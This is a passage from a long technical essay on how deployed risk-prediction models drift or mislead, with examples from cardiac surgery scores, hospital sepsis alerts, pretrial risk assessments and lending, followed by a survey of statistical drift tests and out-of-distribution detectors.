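Predicted risk rose even though deaths fell. By 2011 the average patient was nearly three years older, and fewer operations were simple bypass grafts. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on risky patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. A rise in predicted risk does not harm calibration if the patients really are at higher risk. Calibration worsened because the score did not account for better care, which had lowered the risk for patients with the same characteristics. This is clearest in patients over 80, whose predicted risk barely changed while their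 death rate halved.

The score's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, but deaths fell from about three-quarters of the predicted number to just over a third. If the score overestimated every patient's odds of death by the same factor in a given year, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have had a real risk of about 7% in 2001 and under 4% in 2011. A surgical team that wanted to review every patient with a real risk of 10% or more would have had to raise its cutoff from a predicted risk of about 13% to 24% over that period. These figures are rough because the score overestimated risk most in high-risk patients.

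Drift also distorts comparisons between hospitals. Regulators can judge a heart unit by dividing its deaths by the number the score predicts. By 2011, a unit with average patients and twice the average death rate would have had 5.6 deaths per 100 operations. The score would have predicted 7.6, so the unit would have looked better than expected.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, but it also overestimates deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Observed deaths in each three-month period ranged from 50% to 95% of the predicted number. Each period had only about 100 deaths, so chance explains some of that range. The model overestimated from the start, so the error may reflect a difference between Dutch hospitals and those that supplied its training data as much as any change over time. According to *Risk Stratification in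 Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have developed EuroSCORE 3 to make predictions match current results again.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Heart surgeons had years to notice the drift in their score, but hospitals had only weeks when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data to the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

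| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

A nurse caring for the same number of patients would have received more than twice as many alerts. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained about the volume. Alert rates rose at most of the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones.

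Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients and left the remaining patients sicker on average. That alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert, but only to 14% (953 of 6,634) even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from more patients reaching the threshold.

These figures do not show whether the model was less accurate, because the researchers did not check which patients had sepsis. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died. If patients with a given score were as likely to have sepsis as before, the model was still calibrated and the extra alerts were justified. But if the virus produced the same abnormal vital signs in people without sepsis, the scores were too high. Even accurate alerts could have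 caused problems, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### When the records change

A change in record software can also make a model fail suddenly. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) examines a Boston hospital whose intensive-care units switched from the CareVue record system to MetaVision in 2008. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. A model that used item 211 as an input would have received no heart rate data after the switch, even though nurses were still measuring every patient's heart rate.

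MIMIC-III is a public dataset of one hospital's records, widely used to test medical models. To protect privacy, it shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century, so most studies mix old and new patients when they test a model. For one study, researchers got permission to use the real years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict death, and retrained each model every year on all earlier records.

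Retraining did not prevent the drop in performance, because almost all the earlier records used the old codes. A random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year, and a logistic regression's by 0.13. Most models were slow to recover. A neural network designed to handle missing values began to improve only after about two years of new data.

To remedy this, clinical experts sorted the 181 laboratory results and vital signs into 68 groups, such as heart rate or blood glucose, and converted them to common units. With these groups as inputs, the largest fall in AUROC was 0.06 for the random forest and 0.01 for the logistic regression. On the original codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when tested on shuffled years but averaged 0.76 on future years, so testing only on shuffled years would have hidden much of the problem.

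Nestor and colleagues did not report calibration or error rates at a threshold, but a fall of 0.29 in the AUROC means that the model had largely lost its ability to rank patients by risk, which no new cutoff can restore. The model's inputs had disappeared, whereas in the veterans' hospitals the inputs kept their meaning and the risks changed. The team therefore had to repair the data feed before adjusting the scores could help.

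### Tracking calibration patient by patient

Many hospitals that update their models do so on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. This can lead to unnecessary updates, or leave a poorly calibrated model in use until the next scheduled one. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy et al., 2020) proposes a system that checks calibration after every outcome. Its main component is a dynamic calibration curve, which maps each predicted risk to the rate at which the outcome has occurred among recent patients with that prediction.

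A simplified version uses the calibration line with intercept a and slope b that statisticians fit in an ordinary validation study. Let q be the risk that the line currently gives for a patient. When her outcome is known, the system makes a small correction:

new a = old a + step × (outcome − q)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a patient's predicted risk, q, is 20% and the step is 0.05, the intercept rises by 0.04 if she has the event and falls by 0.01 if she doesn't. These corrections cancel out across such patients if q is right, that is, if one in five of them has the event. The slope gets a similar correction.

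A larger step lets the curve adapt sooner after a shift, but also makes it swing more with chance runs of good or bad outcomes. Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the real odds suddenly halve. With a step of 0.05 and the slope held fixed, the intercept would need about 220 patients on average to move halfway to its new value.

To detect drift, the system records for each patient the distance between the model's prediction and the curve. It keeps a window of recent distances and compares the newer ones with the older ones. If the newer distances are larger by more than chance would explain, the system reports drift and drops the older ones from the window. The hospital can then use data from the remaining patients to update the model, for instance by correcting the intercept and slope of its predictions.

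In simulations, the system detected drift accurately, and the windows it suggested consisted mostly of patients from after the change. Davis and colleagues also tried it in case studies, where nobody could know as precisely when drift had begun. The method also needs outcomes, so for a model that predicts death within 30 days, complete evidence of drift isn't available until a month after the first affected patients arrive, which is longer than the Michigan nurses took to complain.

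### How common drift is

Calibration drift appears often in studies that follow a model for several years. Van Calster and colleagues call it well documented and say that calibration usually varies more over time and between places than discrimination does. These studies can't be used to estimate the percentage of deployed models that drift, because researchers have more reason to examine a model they suspect of failing, and because the kidney and intensive-care studies used stored records to test models that had never guided care.

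Drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. The AUROCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but decision curves showed no effect on their clinical usefulness. An error in predicted risk affects a threshold-based decision only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. The sepsis and delirium datasets were small, so part of the apparent shift may have been due to chance.

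Recent evidence from models running on live data is more limited. The silent run of Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham showed no drift but lasted less than six months, and the CHARTwatch results from Toronto cover only about two years. By comparison, the gap between predicted and observed deaths in heart surgery widened over a decade.

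## When decisions and policies change the outcomes being predicted

The EuroSCORE went out of date as care for heart patients improved. A model can itself change outcomes, because people act on its scores. Suppose a hospital's alert flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone the alert flags, which prevents deterioration in half of the 40.

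| | Nobody acts on the alert | Doctors act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 60 | 40 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| AUROC (flagged or not flagged) | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Every measure of accuracy gets worse even though the alert has spared 20 people, because those patients now count as false alarms. CHARTwatch, the Toronto early-warning system, may have been mildly affected in the same way. Its PPV fell after the silent trial by the amount one would expect if doctors had prevented one in nine of the events among flagged patients.

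### Retraining on patients whom the alert has helped

A hospital that sees its PPV fall by half may retrain the model on recent data, in which patients like the flagged ones deteriorate 20% of the time. If the hospital's alert threshold is a predicted risk of 30%, the retrained model stops flagging these patients. Doctors then stop treating them early, their deterioration rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining brings the alerts back.

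The retrained model correctly estimates a 20% risk for patients who receive an alert and treatment. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, and the new data contain no untreated patients of this kind. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that, for this reason, prognostic models would be "victims of their own success".

The problem can begin when a new model replaces an old one, even before anyone retrains the new one. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4 of SPARRA, which estimates Scottish patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. Family doctors could already see version 3's scores and may have intervened because of them. If a doctor kept a frail patient out of hospital by changing her medicines, her record would train version 4 to score patients like her as low risk.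 Once version 4 replaced version 3, her doctor would no longer be warned about her.

Perdomo and colleagues gave such problems a general form in 2020, under the name performative prediction. The error that matters is the one a model makes on the data that arise after people start using it:

performative risk of θ = E[loss(θ; X, Y)], where (X, Y) follows D(θ)

Here θ is the model, the loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes once θ is in use. In ordinary prediction, D would be the same whichever model the hospital chose.

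A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged. With a threshold of 30%, the hospital has no stable prediction for the flagged group. If the model predicts a 40% risk, doctors treat the patients and 20% deteriorate, but if it predicts 20%, doctors don't treat them and 40% deteriorate. With a threshold of 15%, a prediction of 20% is stable because doctors treat those patients and 20% of them deteriorate.

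A stable model can still produce bad results. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model can be calibrated after deployment and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, suppose savers react to a published forecast so that a bank's chance of collapse always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has the largest average squared error. A forecast of zero would have been accurate and better for the savers. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stable points altogether and argues that the institutions using a model should respond to performativity with continuous work.

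### A harmful rule that makes the model look better

Better accuracy after deployment can be a sign of harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives the therapy only to patients with good predicted survival. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

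A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUROC. Suppose half of the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. While everyone receives radiotherapy, the model has an AUROC of 0.60. After the centre applies the new rule, survival among patients with fast tumours drops to 20%, which widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUROC to 0.71. The AUROC of the helpful alert in the table fell to the same value.

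Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out whether a rise or a fall in the AUROC after deployment indicates harm. If nobody received the treatment before and doctors now treat patients at high risk, a fall means that the model helped and a rise means that it did harm. If everyone received the treatment before and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good outlook, a rise again means harm. These rules hold only when the model adds one yes-or-no feature to a uniform policy and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend them for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly, not for testing new ones.

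They also suggest that a model's benefit to patients could be one reason for poor results such as those of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. That probably explains little of the Michigan result, because doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients the model flagged, so its alerts had little chance to change outcomes.

More surprisingly, they also show that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is no use for deciding on treatment. If the model predicted 40% for a group and was right before deployment, the group's risk under the old policy was 40%. If it is still right afterwards, the risk under the new policy is also 40%, so either doctors treat the group as before or the change in treatment made no difference to its risk. In a real hospital, calibration could also hold by accident, if better treatment offset a sicker population. Still, if an early-warning system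 has stayed perfectly calibrated for two years, the team running it has some reason to check whether anyone acts on its warnings.

### Pretrial risk scores after a change in the rules

Before a trial, American courts decide whether to release a defendant and how closely to supervise him. Many consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record to score the risks of a missed court date and of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence.

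Each jurisdiction then sets its own thresholds by writing a table that turns scores into recommendations. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped draw up the table, according to Skog and Lacoe in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, a score of 6 for missed appearances always leads to the strictest category. That category's label mentioned detention until April 2023, when the county changed it because the tool was meant to recommend conditions for people whom a judge had already decided to release.

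Koepke and Robinson argued in 2018 that tools of this kind overstate risk after bail reform, because their developers used data from before it. If a court starts to send reminders, fewer people miss their hearings, but their scores stay the same. In Bernalillo County, about 45% of defendants with a score of 6 missed a court date, compared with 30% of those with a score of 4. If reminders prevented a third of missed appearances, people with a score of 6 would miss court about as often as people with a score of 4 do now, but the table would still put everyone with a score of 6 under the strictest supervision.

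Advancing Pretrial, whose website lists research on the PSA, explains that pretrial tools use data about people who previously came into contact with the justice system to estimate outcomes "for similar people in the future". This description is fair, but it does not answer the objection, because similar people can have different outcomes under different rules. Local revalidation answers more of the objection because it measures outcomes under recent policy. A professional body for pretrial agencies recommends revalidating every two to three years, and California requires agencies in its pilot programme to validate their tools.

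*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 felony cases from July 2017 to June 2023. The share of defendants who missed a court date rose from 19.7% in cases opened before the pandemic to 29.7% in cases opened during it and 33.5% in cases opened afterwards, a large change in the opposite direction from the one Koepke and Robinson feared. The rate of new criminal activity did not change significantly.

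Severson and Ferguson attribute the rise mainly to a March 2022 state supreme court rule that made status hearings mandatory for defendants who were not in custody. The county held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in the next two years. A defendant counts as a failure if he misses any hearing, so each extra hearing is another chance to fail. If he has an independent 10% chance of missing each hearing, he has a 19% chance of missing at least one of two and a 34% chance of missing at least one of four. Failures can therefore rise by this much without anyone becoming less reliable.

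The rates for these three periods can't show how much of the rise the new rule caused. The pandemic period began two years before the order, so its 29.7% combines cases from before and after the change. The last group consists of cases that opened after 5 May 2023 and closed by the end of June, so it covers eight weeks at most.

The AUROC for missed appearances was 0.66, compared with 0.64 in a 2021 study of the same county, so the ranking accuracy did not reveal that the meaning of a given score had changed. The similar figures are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because the later study's data include the years covered by the 2021 study. A judge who had learned that about one in five released defendants misses court would have been far off.

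Policies also differ between places at the same time. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) validated the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two other judicial districts in New Mexico. The share of defendants who attended all their hearings fell steadily from 90% at a score of 1 to 48.5% at a score of 6. Across all scores, the share was 78.9% in one district but 65.0% in the other, which includes Santa Fe.

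Defendants in the Santa Fe district scored about half a point higher on average. Attendance falls by roughly eight percentage points for each additional point on the scale, so the higher scores explain only about four points of the 14-percentage-point gap in attendance between the districts. The rest must come from something the score does not measure, such as how many hearings the courts schedule or how they record absences. This calculation is rough because the average scores come from a larger set of cases than the attendance rates.

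The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found weak evidence that a one-point increase in the score for missed appearances does not always bring the same increase in failures to appear. A county that moves a cutoff by one point therefore can't assume the effect will be the same everywhere on the scale.

Revalidation is also slow and depends on good records. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases but could use only a fifth of them. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and some of the surviving logs were handwritten. In South Dakota, Policy Research began a validation in 2023 using cases from June 2018 to December 2021. The court may have changed its rules again by the time such a study is published.

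### Outcomes that nobody can observe

All of these studies leave out the people the courts kept in jail. Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines whose outcome enters the data. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson excluded 9,901 cases because the defendant spent no time in the community before the case ended.

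The size of the error depends on how well judges identify the defendants who would miss a hearing. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score and that a judge detains the 50 who seem most likely to miss one, perhaps because of something they said in court. If 30% of the released defendants miss a hearing and 60% of the detained ones would have, the true rate for the score is 45%, but the data show only the 30%. A county that relied on the data and released all 100 would expect 30 of them to miss a hearing, but 45 would. If the judge had detained people at random, the rate among the released defendants would have been a good estimate for all 100.

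Without assumptions about the judges, the data support only a range for the rate of missed court dates. In Bernalillo County, 5,629 of the 22,387 released defendants missed a court date. The rate for both groups together would be 17% if none of the 9,901 excluded defendants would have missed one, and 48% if all of them would have.

Lenders have a more severe version of the same problem. A bank that lends only to people with a credit score of 600 or more has records of many loans just above the cutoff and none below it. If too many of those borrowers default, the bank learns that its cutoff is too low. But it can't learn from its records whether people with a score of 580 would have repaid reliably.

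A hospital alert leaves less unobserved than a decision to detain a defendant. The hospital sees what happens to every patient, whereas a detained defendant has no outcome to observe. But the hospital cannot see what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, which is the outcome needed to check the prediction.

### Learning what would have happened otherwise

A randomised holdout supplies the missing outcomes directly. The hospital withholds the alert for a random sample of the patients the model flags and compares them with the rest. With 100 patients in the holdout and an untreated risk of 40%, the estimate would usually fall between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to show that the recorded 20% understates the untreated risk, but about 20 of the 100 patients would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it.

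Randomly withholding alerts is hard to defend once doctors know that the alert works, but easier when a system is new and nobody knows whether it helps, or when staff can't answer every alert anyway. The hospital could also randomise only patients whose scores are close to the threshold. By the cost rule, acting and holding back have equal expected costs there, so a random choice does little harm if the threshold is well placed. However, this reveals little about patients far above the threshold.

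A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants below its cutoff and treat the defaults as a research cost. A court has fewer options. It could hardly justify jailing people at random, and if it released a random sample of those it would normally detain, some of them might commit crimes against other people. It could more easily randomise reminders or levels of supervision among people it has already decided to release.

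To find out whether a system helps patients overall, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors have access to the model and others do not. The trial compares patient outcomes in the two groups, so the evaluation doesn't rely on the model's accuracy after deployment. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment costs less, but other changes in care can distort the results. However, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that trials typically take a year or more, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model.

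Another approach is to model the intervention, so that the system predicts each patient's risk without treatment. If earlier trials show that treatment prevents a share e of events, then

risk without treatment = risk with treatment / (1 − e)

With a recorded risk of 20% and e = 0.5, this gives 40%, which is correct if treatment prevents half of events. If treatment prevents only 30% of events, the correct figure is 29%. With an alert threshold of 30%, the error in e would trigger alerts for these patients even though the correct figure is below the threshold.

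The hospital could instead estimate the effect of treatment from its own records, but a strict threshold makes this difficult. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a cause of the outcome, alongside the patient's characteristics. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold and nobody below it, the records contain no similar patients who received different treatment, except perhaps right at the threshold. The hospital then can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics that produced it.

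When people override the system, they create some of the missing variation, though seldom at random. In Bernalillo County, judges sometimes ordered stricter or looser conditions than the PSA's table recommended. After adjusting for the score, the length of the case and other factors, Severson and Ferguson found that defendants with stricter conditions than recommended had 31% lower odds of missing court than those whose judges followed the table. Defendants with looser conditions also had lower odds, by 15%, although that estimate is much less certain. Supervision could explain the first result but can't easily explain both. The judges probably knew something about these defendants that the data do not contain.

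## Detecting changed data and unfamiliar cases

Outcomes can take months to arrive, but inputs are available immediately, so a hospital can check early whether this month's patients, as a group, resemble those in the source data, and whether a particular patient does. These two checks need different methods. The average age in a batch of 1,000 patients can be clearly higher than before even though none of them is unusual, and a single knee X-ray sent to a system for chest X-rays will hardly change the month's averages.

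### Comparing a new batch with the source data

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. They divide a variable such as income into bins and compare the share of people in each bin:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

According to Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the PSI usually uses ten bins, each holding about 10% of the old data. For a smaller example, suppose three age groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the old applicants and make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the new ones. The groups' terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, which add up to a PSI of 0.063.

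By custom, a PSI below 0.10 counts as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as large change. These cutoffs have a weak basis because they ignore the sample size. If nothing has changed, the average PSI is still about

(number of bins − 1) × (1/n_old + 1/n_new)

With ten bins and 100 people in each sample, the PSI averages 0.18 when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.10 by chance about five times in six. With 10,000 people in each sample, the average is 0.0018. A PSI of 0.02 would then be overwhelming evidence of a change, but it is below the rule's 0.10 cutoff.

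The cutoffs also have no connection to error rates. If a machine in the blood test example reads 0.3 too high, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.9%. The PSI of the scores stays below 0.09 however the hospital draws the bins, so the change would still count as small under the rule.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes sample size into account. It compares the shares of old and new cases at or below each value of a variable, and uses the largest gap between the two shares. With 200 cases in each group, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

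A model may have 50 inputs, and a hospital that tests each at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an input is flagged only if its test is significant at the 0.1% level. This raises the gap needed for an alarm from 14 to about 19.5 points. A machine that read half a standard deviation too high would produce a true gap of about 19 points in the blood test scores. A hospital that tested only the scores would probably notice the fault, but one that tested them along with 49 other variables could easily miss it.

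Testing variables one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Patients' heights and weights could each have the same distribution as before, but with the weights now assigned to the wrong patients. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. It uses a kernel, a function k that measures the similarity of two cases and falls from 1 for identical cases towards 0 for very different ones:

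MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero because an old case is as similar to a new case as to another old one. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, statisticians pool all the cases, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the result, perhaps 999 times.

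The fourth method trains a classifier on half of the cases to tell old ones from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If there are as many old cases as new ones and both come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be about 50%. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53% is hard to explain by chance. The Granada pathology researchers used such a classifier to investigate why their benign slides scored too high.

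### How well batch tests work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs, to which they applied noise, rotations and other artificial shifts. The best method ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each output of an image classifier, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% and 67%. Label shift was hard to detect. When they removed images of one class, the best method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

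In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. They applied MMD to a compressed version of each image together with a classifier's predictions for 14 conditions. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

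Kore and colleagues also made artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test gave a significant result when they replaced only 5% with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were aged 65 or over. For men, it took 40%, and with samples of 500 images no replacement they tried was enough. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. Because the test detects some groups less readily than others, a hospital that gets no significant result can't assume that every group's share of patients has stayed the same.

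The pandemic may have harmed the model's performance even though the AUROC stayed stable, because the AUROC averages over 14 conditions and all thresholds. In the artificial shifts, results for individual conditions changed more than the averages. Kore and colleagues propose collecting reliable diagnoses and retesting the model after an alarm, which is sensible when diagnoses are expensive. The hospital would still have to plan for false alarms, since a weekly test at the 5% level will produce two or three a year even if nothing changes.

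Newer tests are designed to need fewer cases. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends a method called Detectron for samples of fewer than 100. Detectron trains extra classifiers to agree with the model on the source data but disagree with it on the new cases. This is difficult if the new cases resemble the source data, because agreeing on one group largely forces agreement on the other. If the classifiers can easily disagree with the model on the new cases, the source data probably give little guidance about those cases.

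### Three scores for a single unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each input is, so the system can send unfamiliar cases to a person. Batch tests can't be used this way because they don't show whether to trust the model on a particular patient.

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability. An image classifier first computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

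probability of class k = exp(z_k) / sum over all classes of exp(z_j)

The detector treats an input as unfamiliar if its largest softmax probability is low. A cat-or-dog classifier gives a top probability of 95% for logits of 4 and 1, and also for logits of 1 and −2, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, softmax probabilities compare the known classes with one another and do not necessarily show whether the input belongs to any of them. A photograph of an aeroplane could get a high probability for "dog" because it looks much more like a dog than a cat, even if it looks very little like either.

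The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −ln(sum over all classes of exp(z_j))

The energy is −4.05 for the first pair of logits and −1.05 for the second. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so this detector can distinguish two images that softmax gives the same confidence.

Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. It measures how far an input's features f lie from the average μ of familiar cases, allowing for how the features vary together:

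distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two features, it also depends on how they are correlated. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in weight has a distance of 4.7, because that combination is rare.

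### The detector's own threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, which gives the detector its own sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 70% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 70 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 70 of its 565 alarms, or 12%, are right. For half of its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.7%.

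Real detectors often do worse than 70%. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test built from a well-known photograph collection, the best supervised detector still accepted 64.4% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, about one in 15 of its alarms would be for an unfamiliar image. *MOOD* (2026) found that detectors performed close to chance on models that predict the properties of materials. Using them to decide which predictions to withhold achieved at most 37% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would have brought.

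A team can set the threshold from familiar data alone by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate, but then it doesn't know how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. If the team tunes the detector on a collection of unfamiliar examples, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that the detector may learn to recognise that particular collection, and a test on held-back examples from the same collection would not reveal the problem. The detector's performance also depends on the underlying classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image models and found that many did worse on models that weren't trained with the standard method. A hospital that updates its classifier should therefore test the detector again.

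A distance threshold can fail badly, as it did with a cough detector. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed classifier to decide whether a sound recording contains a cough. They split about 24,000 recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices into validation and test halves. They calculated an average and a covariance matrix from the coughs that the classifier correctly detected in the validation half, so that they could reject any supposed cough whose Mahalanobis distance from that average was too large. On the validation half, a cutoff of 39.5 gave the highest F1 score, the average of PPV and sensitivity used in the Korean study.

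| At a cutoff of 39.5 | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| PPV | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Sensitivity | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| Average distance of correctly detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

The validation coughs had also supplied the average and the covariance matrix, which placed them too close to the centre. Distribution shift is an unlikely cause of the gap, because both halves came from one dataset. If the reference comes from n cases with p features each, the average squared distance of those same cases is almost exactly p. For new cases from the same normal distribution, it is about p × n/(n − p). If the network used 960 features, a common size for networks of this type, and the reference came from 1,900 coughs, about as many as the classifier found in the test half, typical distances would be 31 for the validation coughs and 44 for new ones. This error alone could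 therefore explain nearly the whole gap.

In the test half of Solkhan and colleagues' data, the distance separated true coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86. A cutoff that kept 90% of the true coughs would have removed 65% of the false alarms. They picked that cutoff using the test labels, so the result shows what the distance could do with a well-placed cutoff rather than what a user would get at home. They would have needed a third set of coughs, separate from both the reference and the test sets, to choose the cutoff without using the test labels.

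### Whether the detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better thresholds would not fully solve the problem, because common detection scores don't directly measure whether an input comes from a new source. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure a classifier is about the known classes, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. An input from a new source can look ordinary by either measure. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

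A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a cup and a lamp, all known classes, so no single label is clearly right. On such photographs, uncertainty scores separated familiar images from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks solve this problem by learning richer features. They trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a hard set of new classes, and the best practical detector did worse.

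Another approach is to teach the classifier an extra class for "anything else". One such classifier, for keyboards and porcupines, was trained with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. That is a poor trade for a hospital that wants its model to cope with a new scanner.

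*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) partly defends the detectors. It found that one benchmark had placed a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar ones. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some published failures come from faulty tests. But the paper describes its findings as reinforcing the critique, and a mislabelled benchmark can't explain why a network confuses cats with dogs.

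The cough study suggests a better defence of detectors. Its distance score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and it didn't need to identify where a recording came from to do that. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes judging detectors on errors and unfamiliar inputs together, since success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did relatively poorly at predicting a model's mistakes. The critique is right about what the scores measure, but a detector is still useful to a hospital if the cases it flags contain many more errors than the rest, which the hospital can check with a sample of its own cases.

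### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

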